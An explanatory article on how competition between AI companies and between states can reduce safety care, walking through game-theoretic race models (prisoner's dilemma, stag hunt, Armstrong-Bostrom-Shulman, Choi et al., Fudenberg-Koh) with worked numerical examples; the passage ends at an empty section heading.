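# Competition between human groups as a cause of lower safety in AI development

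## The claim and the conditions it rests on

Companies and governments compete to develop artificial intelligence, and many researchers regard that competition as a danger in its own right. They claim that rivalry leads each developer to take less care than it would without rivals, so that all of them accept risks that none of them wanted. An AI race, in this sense, is competition between developers or states, rather than between AI systems, in which simply being ahead in AI brings a reward.

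Applied to companies, the claim is about frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest existing capability. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argued that competition could lead these companies to underinvest in safety even if they would prefer lower risks. All three authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote it. OpenAI's Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

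The claim also applies to states, which compete for power rather than market share. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes governments that rush to deploy a risky technology because a rival may otherwise deploy it first. In doing so, they endanger their own citizens, their adversaries' citizens and those of neutral countries. Fear can drive this competition as much as ambition. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe and lead it to respond.

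Specialists take the claim seriously. Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). "Competitive dynamics", which covered both developers and states, ranked among the five most severe, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts put the chance of it causing catastrophic harm (for example, more than a million deaths) within five years at 16.6% if current practice continued, and at between 5 and 10% if governments and companies adopted pragmatic countermeasures. These figures summarise expert beliefs and are not evidence that the mechanism works as described.

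The outcome is usually called a race to the bottom. Each rival lowers a standard because the others might, and all end below the level they would have chosen together. The idea comes from American company law. According to the encyclopedia entry *Race to the bottom*, Delaware copied New Jersey's permissive law to attract companies, and the contest ended when Governor Woodrow Wilson tightened New Jersey's rules. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means discussed the idea in 1932, and Justice Louis Brandeis used it in a Supreme Court opinion a year later. In 1974 the lawyer William Cary counted 40% of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange as Delaware corporations and called for national standards. Later scholars have doubted that Delaware still has any serious competitor, so even the original case is open to dispute.

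### Less care, in observable terms

"Less cautious" has to mean something an outsider could check. Askell and colleagues describe responsible development as testing a system's safety and security while building it, assessing its social effects before release, abandoning projects that don't meet a high standard, and delaying release until there is evidence that the system is safe. A developer that became less cautious would then test less, release earlier, have weaker safeguards against misuse or malfunction, or make weaker promises about any of these.

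One example is the time given to safety testing. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) relays a Financial Times report, based on eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had recently given its testers only days to assess new models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for the later model o3. People involved also described the work as less thorough and short of resources, so better tools may not fully explain the shorter tests. Developers can also change their safety promises. Anthropic's 2026 policy revision introduced a competitor-contingent commitment, a safety promise whose content depends on what rival developers do.

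### Why two rivals both end up hasty

A small game shows how the claim is supposed to work. Two developers, A and B, each choose once between care and haste, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers, with A's first, rank the outcomes for each developer by everything that developer cares about.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is hasty** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

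If B is careful, A gets 3 points by being careful and 4 by being hasty. If B is hasty, A gets 1 point by being careful and 2 by being hasty. Haste therefore gives A one more point whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both choose haste and get 2 points each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful.

A would cut corners even if it fully trusted B to be careful. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B being careful. A's expected payoff is 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, if it is careful, and 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*, if it cuts corners. Cutting corners is therefore worth one point more whatever *p* is.

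Mutual haste is an equilibrium because no party gains by slowing down alone. The game is also a collective action problem because each party does best by rushing, yet all are worse off when they all rush. This version of the game is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950.

The table leaves out the public. A price war is a collective action problem for the companies in it, but their customers gain. Askell and colleagues therefore treat a race to the bottom on safety as the case where the result is worse for both the companies and society.

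### Four conditions behind the numbers

The 4 in the table, the reward for being hasty against a careful rival, rests on several assumptions. One is that time, staff or computing power spent on safety slows a developer down. The extent to which it does is called the speed-safety trade-off. Askell and colleagues assume only that money spent on safety adds less to speed than the best alternative use of it would. But customers also pay for reliable systems, so care that improves reliability can help a developer compete. The political scientist Allan Dafoe therefore suggests using the word "safety" in this debate only for care that does not improve performance. Competition could reduce safety in that sense, by drawing resources away from precautions against rare or distant harms, even while it improves the reliability that buyers notice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise denies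 that competition always reduces safety, and argues that its effects need to be established in each setting.

Developers must also benefit from being ahead of their rivals. A first-mover advantage is a lasting gain from releasing or arriving first. It can come from patents and secrets, customers who find it hard to switch, or early access to scarce chips, data and talent. But latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some of the business literature that Askell and colleagues cite finds that these benefits often outweigh those of being first. They present their own argument as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios with at least a moderate first-mover advantage. The competition doesn't need an end point, since a permanent contest to stay ahead creates the same incentive.

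This condition is more disputed when the competitors are states. The White House titled its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race", but Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the contest with China is neither a race nor worth running. If they are right about the prize, a mistaken belief in it can still be enough to make a government hurry.

The third assumption is that part of the harm falls on others. An externality is an effect of an action, good or bad, that falls on others and that the actor therefore ignores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI-generated intimate images, whose victims suffer harm that the developer does not. The outcome of the game depends heavily on how much of the harm falls on the developer. Suppose haste by either or both parties creates a risk of disaster that lowers each party's payoff by 1.5 points. Against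 a careful rival, A still gets 3 from care but now gets only 2.5 from haste. Against a hasty rival, A gets −0.5 from care and 0.5 from haste. Mutual care and mutual haste are now both equilibria, and A does better by being careful whenever it thinks the chance that B will be careful is above two-thirds.

Game theorists call this version a coordination game or stag hunt, and it is the basis of a serious objection to using the prisoner's dilemma as a model of AI development. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries seeking artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, haste is the better choice whatever the rival does only while the expected gain from jumping ahead exceeds the shared harm from the added risk. In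 *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 10% chance of losing control of AI is enough to turn the game into a stag hunt for someone who thinks losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good. The objection refutes the claim that the logic of the game makes restraint impossible, but the practical problem remains, because a party that expects its rival to be hasty will still be hasty itself.

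Competition could still reduce safety even if developers bore all the harm they caused. Dafoe points out that a competitor may rationally accept more danger to itself to keep up. When one party raises its chance of winning, it lowers the other's, which is also an externality, even if nobody outside the contest gets hurt.

Finally, the game assumes that no binding agreement is possible. Both players would gladly accept a common rule that binds all competitors, because it would raise each player's payoff from 2 to 3. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and market forces have raised the minimum level of safety to an acceptable one.

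States have no regulator above them. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation between the United States and China would need ways to verify what each side is doing. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, argues that traditional arms control suits AGI badly and proposes alternatives such as an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses. Repeated interaction can partly substitute for a contract, however, because each rival can respond to the other's rushing by rushing too, if it can detect it. Askell and colleagues therefore consider the one-shot game too pessimistic.

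### When the pressure is greatest

The table shows competition as either present or absent, but Dafoe's definition makes it a matter of degree. Competitive pressure is the rate at which a party's chance of winning rises as it invests more in winning, with the rival's investment held fixed. This rate is zero if a lottery decides the winner, because effort doesn't change the odds. It is close to zero for a party so far ahead or behind that extra effort would make little difference.

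Extra effort raises a developer's chance of winning most when rivals are level and effort reliably turns into performance. An extra month of work changes the result only if the developer would otherwise have lost by less than a month, which is most likely in a close race. Suppose the month raises a developer's chance of finishing first from 50% to 60% when it is level with its rival. For a developer two years ahead, the chance might rise from 98% to 99%. If the month has to come out of safety testing, the level developer gains ten times as much by cutting the testing. Dafoe expects rising pressure to drive some competitors out, while those who remain put more into winning and less into everything else they value.

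Askell and colleagues also expect cooperation to be harder when the frontrunners are close, in line with a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. But a narrower gap can sometimes reduce the danger. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a capable state that is somewhat behind a bitter enemy may gamble on an unsafe technology because it has no other way to win, so the danger falls if it catches up.

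### What a developer without rivals would do

A decline in care during a race is weak evidence that the race caused it. The race's effect is the difference between how careful the developer is and how careful it would be without rivals, which would still be less than perfectly careful. Askell and colleagues expect a profit-seeking company certain of being first to invest in safety as far as regulators, courts and customers gave it reason to. If it could also keep later entrants out, customers would put even less pressure on it, though still some.

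Suppose twelve months of testing would be best for society, a monopolist would do eight, and a developer with close rivals does two. Rivalry then accounts for six months of the ten-month shortfall. Slowing the race would not add the other four months of testing, because even a monopolist would skip them.

Several motives other than rivalry could produce those four months, or be mistaken for rivalry in the other six. A company overconfident about its system sees little reason to test it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that managers probably put short-term revenue growth ahead of long-term safety, which they could do even without competitors. Ideology is harder to separate from rivalry. Arbel and Tokson recall that President Trump, soon after taking office, rescinded his predecessor's safety reporting requirements for AI companies. A government hostile to regulation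 in general might have done so even if China had no AI industry.

One person can also have mixed motives. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, sees the need for defensive systems as the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly, which is a reason for speed other than winning. Pachocki also hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards, as one would expect from someone who feels held back by rivals.

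Developers' attitudes to common rules can help show whether rivalry is what lowers their safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita infers that firms may support regulation because common constraints relieve the pressure to keep pace. A developer driven by rivalry should therefore welcome a rule that binds everyone but refuse to slow down alone. One driven by optimism or by impatience for revenue should want neither the rule nor a slowdown of its own. This test is imperfect, since a market leader might also favour rules that burden newcomers.

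Better evidence would show that a developer's care changes with the competition it faces. For example, it might bring a release forward after a rival's announcement, or test for longer once a rival falls behind. The reports about OpenAI's testing provide some evidence of this kind. According to The Decoder, sources said OpenAI was releasing models faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. This is direct testimony about the cause, but it is anonymous and second-hand, and it doesn't show how long OpenAI would have tested o3 without competitors.

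## Racing for the prize of being first

Unlike the two-by-two game, in which developers can choose only between care and haste, models in which they choose a degree of safety or a release date can show how much a race reduces care.

### How much safety a lead can buy

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The paper appeared in a journal in 2016, and several later models build on it. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and then picks a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first, so each added unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70%.

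A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster. Here *e* is enmity, which measures how much worse a team finds a rival's safe victory than its own. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* = 0, and finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

In the model, a team without rivals would choose total safety, because the only drawback of safety is falling behind in the race. All the danger in the model therefore comes from competition, although real developers would take some risks even without rivals. The model's percentages illustrate how rivalry works under these assumptions and are not forecasts.

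The clearest case is the one in which every team knows every team's capability. Let the leader be ahead of its nearest rival by Δ and choose safety *s*. To overtake, the follower must pick a safety level below *s* − Δ, and its payoff from winning is then just under *s* − Δ. If it accepts defeat, the leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*, and the follower gets *s*(1 − *e*). It prefers to lose as long as

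*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster drops to 40%. The follower then gains nothing by overtaking, because winning at safety 0.3 and losing to a leader at safety 0.6 (0.6 × 0.5) are both worth 0.3 to it. If the leader chose a safety of 0.8 instead, overtaking would be worth almost 0.5 to the follower and losing only 0.4. If the lead is zero, the leader takes no precautions at any level of enmity above zero.

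The same arithmetic has a consequence that Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose two teams have enmity 1 and a lead of 0.3, and the leader publicly commits to total safety before the follower chooses. The follower now wins, but it only needs to cut its safety to just under 0.7. The chance of disaster falls from 70% to about 30%, while the leader's payoff drops from 0.3 to 0. In this model, the follower is careless only because the leader is hard to beat, and the leader keeps its pace because it would otherwise lose. Developers often give a different reason for staying ahead, which is that a less careful rival would win instead.

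### What the teams know, and how many there are

The teams behave differently if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each of the *n* teams then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises that chance by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth *se*, the safety level times the enmity. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), again with a maximum of 1.

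In the intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability. Strong teams expect to win even if they take precautions, while weak teams accept more risk for a chance of winning. With two teams and enmity 1, for example, a team with capability *x* chooses safety *x*/2.

The formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ is 2, so that capability can vary by twice what total safety costs.

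| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every row, and more teams usually increase it. When capabilities are public, extra teams increase the danger by narrowing the capability gap between the top two, which averages µ/(*n* + 1). When teams know nothing, extra teams make each one less likely to win, so each has less reason to worry about the safety of its own AI. But extra teams reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, because only weak teams then take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a larger field. At µ = 5 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five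 lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

Surprisingly, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. Which of the other two conditions is more dangerous can vary. With two teams, µ = 1 and enmity 0.5, the chance of disaster is 42% when all capabilities are public and 56% when each team knows only its own. Taken at face value, the finding that knowledge makes the race more dangerous would count against publishing comparisons of rival AI systems.

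But it depends on the extreme assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops that assumption in a version for two states. In this version, the chance of winning rises smoothly with the lead, at a rate called decisiveness. With a lead of 0.3 in score, the leader wins 57% of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and 95% at 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. When knowledge is public, rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, while those who discover that they are close cut safety drastically. The first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, so public knowledge usually makes the race safer than private knowledge does. Progress in AI research involves a good deal of luck, so the finding about information is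 a weak basis for secrecy. The finding about enmity is more robust, because greater enmity still lowers safety when luck plays a part.

### Dividing the same resources among more firms

Adding a team to the Armstrong model also adds a new source of capability. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead hold the industry's total resources fixed and vary the number of firms that share them. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. As the number of firms grows, a larger part of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

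A simplified example, not taken from the paper, shows how this can happen. Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all the resources put into speed. If two firms put in 50 units each and one moves another unit from safety to speed, its chance rises from 50% to about 50.5%. If ten firms put in 10 units each, the same move raises a firm's chance from 10% to about 10.9%, nearly twice the gain. Each of the ten firms also has less to lose by reducing safety, because the safety of its own AI matters only if it wins, which happens one time in ten rather than one in two.

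In the model, reaching AGI has a positive expected payoff for the firm that gets there only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size the expected payoff is negative, but firms race anyway because, as Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago account, a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part.

In a hypothetical race among ten equal firms, safe AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, and a disaster means a loss of 40 for every firm. If the chance of disaster is 10%, winning is worth 9 − 4 = 5. If fragmentation has raised the chance to 30%, winning is worth 7 − 12 = −5, and every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. Yet a firm that drops out still expects to lose 12, because the other nine carry on. Staying in gives it a one-in-ten chance of a prize worth 7 on average, which reduces its expected loss to 11.3. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared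 Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the same effect in a race between two powers, where the shared disaster cancels out when each side compares moving with waiting.

The cancellation holds only if one party's withdrawal leaves the danger unchanged, which is a strong requirement. In the ten-firm example, quitting is the better choice if it lowers the chance of disaster from 30% to below about 28%. One firm's departure could well lower it that much if, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find, less fragmented industries race more safely. An executive who argues for staying because quitting would change nothing is therefore relying on a factual claim about rivals.

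Restraint by a single firm also has a better chance of working here than in the Armstrong model. A firm that can credibly commit to slower and safer development may benefit, because its competitors should respond by slowing down too, but making the commitment believable is difficult. According to the University of Chicago account, a public project that put safety before speed could have a similar effect on private competitors.

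More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical market size. When there are few firms, extra resources can make the outcome safer, because each firm can spend on safety as well as speed. When there are many, extra resources make it more dangerous. Limits on computing power could therefore reduce the danger in an industry with many firms and increase it in an industry with few. The model does not establish whether the real AI industry is above or below the critical size.

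### Releasing too early, or waiting too long

A company can also be careless by releasing a finished system before testing it enough. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study this decision in a model with two firms and two periods. Each firm has a product that may be unsafe. It can release the product in the first period, or spend that period on test releases and then decide whether to release it fully. A test detects an unsafe product with some probability and never flags a safe one. A full release always reveals whether the product is safe, and the firm can then withdraw it.

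The firms' decisions affect each other for two reasons. A firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market if its rival joins later. Developers also build their systems by similar methods, so their products' risks are correlated, and one firm's failure is evidence that the other's product is unsafe too.

Choi and colleagues compare what the two firms do with what would maximise their combined profit. They call it a race to the bottom only if both firms release in the first period when their combined profit would be highest if neither did. This comparison excludes other causes of early release, such as firms ignoring harm to the public. Even if the law made firms pay enough for harm that a monopolist would release at the best time for society, competition could still make firms release earlier.

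A numerical example illustrates their formulas. A firm alone in the market earns $100 million per period from a safe product and loses $100 million from an unsafe one, and there is a 52% chance that the product is unsafe. Tests catch every unsafe product. An untested release loses $4 million on average in the first period, and the firms learn nothing from it that they would not learn from a test, so their combined profits would be highest if they waited for the test.

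However, an early release also wins later market share, which is valuable if both products turn out to be safe. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both are safe is about 35.5%. If the first mover keeps 70% of the market instead of half, the extra 20 percentage points are worth $7.1 million on average, more than the $4 million loss. Each firm therefore releases early whatever it expects the other to do. Neither gets ahead, and each ends up $2 million worse off than if both had waited.

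If the first mover keeps only 60%, the later gain is about $3.6 million, which doesn't cover the loss from releasing alone. But if the rival also releases, the two firms split the first-period market and its liabilities, so each expects to lose $2 million, which the later gain covers. There are now two equilibria, one where both firms wait and one where both release. Choi and colleagues call the second a race to the bottom driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out. At a 55% share, the gain is only $1.8 million, which doesn't cover even the shared loss, so both firms wait.

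A FOMO-driven race needs a milder remedy than the race at 70% because, as in the stag hunt, each firm would gladly wait if it were confident that the other would. At 70%, that confidence doesn't help, because a firm still gains about $3.1 million more by releasing early than by waiting, even if its rival is certain to wait.

Similar products make racing more likely. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 1 in the 60% case increases the chance that both products are safe to 48%. The later gain becomes $4.8 million, enough to make each firm release early whatever its rival does. A firm whose product works can then expect its competitor's product to work too, so it has reason to compete for market share.

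But similarity can also produce the opposite problem. If tests miss some defects, a firm can learn more about its own product from a rival's release than from testing, and for free. In the next example, the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, and they have a 58% chance of being unsafe. Tests catch 80% of unsafe products, and the first mover keeps 55% of the market. The table gives each firm's average profit over both periods in millions of dollars, with A's first.

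| | B releases early | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A releases early** | 13.0, 13.0 | 7.1, 18.9 |
| **A waits** | 18.9, 7.1 | 10.6, 10.6 |

Waiting is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore wait and earn 10.6 each, although they would have earned 13 each by releasing together. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but here the firms are too cautious for their own interests instead of too hasty, because each wants to free-ride on the other's experience.

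Choi and colleagues call this outcome insufficient entry, but the delay is too long only when judged by the firms' own profits. If an unsafe product would do the public great harm, far beyond what the firm pays, and both periods count equally, society does best when neither firm releases in the first period. Competition then protects the public, because the firms would have released early if they had coordinated.

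Which distortion appears depends largely on the risk. With liability equal to one period's profit, equal weight on both periods, and a first mover that keeps 75% of the market, the model has three regimes:

- When the chance of an unsafe product is between 50% and 60%, competition can produce a race to the bottom.
- Between 60% and about 73%, firms can wait too long because each hopes to learn from the other's release.
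- Above 73%, neither firm releases early, and neither would if they coordinated.

When the risk of an unsafe product is below 50%, early release is profitable, and the firms would choose it even as partners. Within the first two regimes, the distortion occurs only for some combinations of test accuracy and similarity. FOMO-driven races can occur even in the middle regime, which widens the danger zone. A larger first-mover advantage extends the racing regime to higher risks, but never above two-thirds. These percentages are high only because liability is low in the example. If an unsafe product cost the firm 99 times its profit for a period, an untested early release would lose money on average at any risk above 1%.

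More accurate tests do not reliably reduce the distortion. They reduce the need to learn from a release, which lowers the combined profit from releasing early, but they also remove a firm's reason to wait and watch its rival. In most of the cases Choi and colleagues examine, improving the tests first increases the distortion and then reduces it, or does so only in part of the range.

The model assumes that a company can reverse a release, and it leaves out spending on safety. It fits a faulty product, which a company can recall, better than a catastrophe, which no recall would undo. If withdrawal were impossible, a company would learn from its own early release too late to limit the damage.

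### What happens without the shared assumptions

All these races depend on a prize that competitors lose if a rival wins. In the Armstrong model, every team chooses total safety if enmity is zero. In the Choi model with perfect tests, firms have no reason to release a risky product early if the first mover keeps only half the market. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that firms see enormous value in being first.

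It is uncertain whether AGI would bring such a prize. RAND distinguishes a temporary head start from a "decisive economic advantage", in which better AI, wider use and reinvestment reinforce one another until followers can no longer catch up. *Against Racing to AGI* questions whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. If the lead were temporary, the case for sacrificing safety to get it would be much weaker, though developers would have to recognise this in time to act on it.

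Developers could also agree to shrink the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adapts the Armstrong model to firms in discussing proposals that AI developers promise to share exceptionally large profits. According to the paper, enmity is below 1 if being first brings only a modest advantage or if a disaster would damage an economy on which the losers also depend. Profit-sharing would lower it further. If a winner who would otherwise take everything gives the loser a quarter of the gains, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25, which is equivalent to an enmity of two-thirds. A lead of 0.3 then supports a safety level of 0.45 instead of 0.3. Such a promise helps only if rivals believe that the winner will keep it.

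The models of Armstrong and Bueno de Mesquita also require safety to slow development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states as a fact that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier. The models assume this and provide no evidence for it. If total safety reduced progress by only half as much, a lead of 0.3 at enmity 1 would support a safety level of 0.6, and if safety did not reduce progress at all, any lead would be enough for total safety. At the other extreme, where teams hardly differ in capability and corner-cutting decides the race, the only equilibrium is to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest directing research towards technical approaches in which risk-taking brings little reward.

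In the Choi model, a firm that pursues safety loses time in the market. The model's free-riding result depends least on a race, since it requires neither a large first-mover advantage nor a choice between spending on safety and spending on speed. It does require that tests be imperfect and that a firm can learn from its rival's experience.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so the loser's carelessness harms nobody directly. When the loser's precautions also matter, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous, because each side relies on the other's efforts to prevent a disaster that would affect both. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same change. If a second, losing AI could also destroy everyone, building it adds danger, and above some level of risk each side would rather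 pause even if the other does not. The conclusions differ because Emery-Xu and colleagues ask how careful two states will be once both are racing, while the other analysis lets each side choose not to build at all. The Armstrong model has no such option, so somebody always builds the AI.

Each team in the Armstrong model chooses its safety level once. The paper suggests that real teams might reach the same point gradually, with each cutting safety a little in response to the others' cuts. But this would take time, during which teams could respond in other ways. A leader who discovers late in development that its system is dangerous could use its remaining lead to work on safety, and a follower could match a rival's restraint. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports that in Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model, where two firms keep adjusting their pace, perpetual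 racing is possible when the risk of disaster is low but not when it is high. A single-choice model cannot include that kind of restraint, so its prediction is most reliable when rivals cannot see one another's precautions or when the race will be over before they can react.

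## Setting the pace when a disaster would hit everyone

A disaster that ruined every AI developer would also ruin the one that caused it, so each developer has a reason for care that most polluters lack. But that reason doesn't account for the harm to everyone else. Suppose three companies each expect $300 billion in future profits, and one of them can speed up in a way that adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would ruin all three. Speeding up costs that company $3 billion on average and costs its rivals another $6 billion in total. The company will speed up for any gain above $3 billion, although the added danger costs the three of them $9 billion and may cost the public far more.

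Whether a developer has more reason to slow down or to keep racing depends partly on how its rivals respond to restraint. A developer that slows down while its rivals continue at full speed falls behind and gains little safety, but if they slow down too, it keeps its position and the industry becomes safer. Showing this requires a model in which developers watch one another and keep adjusting their speed.

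### Keeping pace with safety work

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can develop at any speed from zero (a pause) to one (full speed) and can change speed at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the more capable firm sets the frontier. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed *g*, between zero and one, which neither firm controls. Their progress determines the safety threshold, which is the highest capability that is safe at that date.

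The firms face no danger while the frontier stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both face a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens if none has happened yet. A hazard rate of 3% a year means a 26% chance of disaster over ten years. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

A firm's profit rises by α with each unit of its own progress and falls by a smaller amount, β, with each unit of its rival's. If both firms advance at full speed, their profits grow at a rate of α − β. Firms discount future profits at a rate *r*.

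Fudenberg and Koh focus on two strategies in this game, racing and pacing. Racing means developing at full speed whatever happens, while a firm that paces deliberately develops more slowly than it could so that safety work can keep up. If two firms are level and both pace, they go at full speed until they reach the threshold, then advance at the same speed as the threshold. If one firm is behind, it goes at full speed to catch up, and the leader slows down to let it once doing so is in the leader's interest.

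The simplest case is a hazard rate λ that is the same at any distance above the threshold. Take two level firms standing on the threshold. If both pace forever, profits grow at *g*(α − β) without danger, and each firm is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) times its current yearly profit. If both race forever, profits grow at α − β, but the danger works like extra discounting, and each firm is worth 1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)) times its current profit. Pacing is at least as good when

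*r* + λ − (α − β) ≥ *r* − *g*(α − β), which simplifies to λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The left side is the danger that racing adds, and the right side is the extra growth it brings. With *g* = 0.5 and α − β = 0.04, racing adds two percentage points to annual growth, so the firms prefer pacing together if the hazard rate is at least 2% a year.

When both firms slow down, each grows more slowly but also loses less to its rival's progress. A leader that slows down while its rival races still loses as much to that progress, so it gives up (1 − *g*)α in growth instead of (1 − *g*)(α − β). If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, that is 5% a year instead of 2%. These two cutoffs divide the possible hazard rates into three regions. The table gives an example from each, with a discount rate of 8% and values in years of current profit.

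| Hazard rate above the threshold | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Strategies that are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 16.7 | 20.0 | Racing only |
| 3% a year | 16.7 | 14.3 | Racing and pacing |
| 6% a year | 16.7 | 10.0 | Pacing only |

In the 1% example, both firms are better off racing together than pacing together, so neither would want a common rule even if someone could enforce it. Yet a race that never stops will eventually end in disaster at any constant hazard rate above zero. The firms accept this because they count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also counted losses to society. In this example, pacing together becomes the better choice for both firms if a disaster costs each of them about 17 years of profit on top of the profits it loses by closing. Liability or regulation could therefore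 get the firms to pace where an agreement between them could not.

At 3%, both firms would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. This is the stag hunt again, except that the firms can now see and respond to each other's moves. They can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either one stops pacing. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from this region, a leader that slows down when its rival is determined to race ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. Racing earns the leader only 1.5% more, but that is enough to keep it racing.

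At 6%, a firm that found itself ahead would slow down even if its rival never did, because holding back the frontier removes the danger until the rival catches up. A plan to race regardless is therefore no longer believable. The firms may still spend some time in danger. In an example just above the upper cutoff, a leader that starts beyond the threshold races further past it before pausing, which preserves its lead for a while.

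Fiercer rivalry can unexpectedly make pacing possible at much lower levels of danger, because the firms gain little from advancing together. If β rises from 0.06 to 0.09, so that progress mostly takes business from the other firm, the lower cutoff drops from 2% to 0.5% while the upper one stays at 5%. But racing is still possible at every level where it was before, so the outcome depends more on what each firm expects of the other.

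### Two kinds of safety progress

In the model, safety work can either move the threshold faster or make it less dangerous to be above it. The two have opposite effects on the incentive to race.

If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 1% and 2.5%. The firms now give up less growth by pacing, so they are more willing to do it. If safety work instead cuts the hazard rate above the threshold from 3% to 1.5%, pacing can no longer last and only racing can. A pair of firms that had been pacing, and so faced no danger, would then race and face a 14% chance of disaster over ten years. A measure that makes overshooting less harmful can therefore leave everyone in more danger, unless something other than fear of disaster also holds the firms back.

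In this model, an agreement to pace is easier to sustain early than after a long race, because a pause does not end the danger until safety work catches up with existing systems. With a hazard rate of 3% and the other values as before, two evenly matched firms will pause if safety work needs less than about 3.4 years to catch up. If it needs longer, they keep racing, because they would give up too much growth by pausing while still facing the danger.

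The model leaves out some obstacles. It assumes that both firms know the hazard rate and agree on it, whereas real developers disagree widely about the danger. Suppose one firm believes the hazard rate is 1% and the other believes it is 3%. The optimist prefers racing to pacing, so it races, and the other races because it expects no restraint. Evidence that persuaded the optimist could matter more than any promise between the two. The model also assumes that the firms have no influence over *g*, although real developers do much of the safety research themselves and might do less of it under pressure.

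### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

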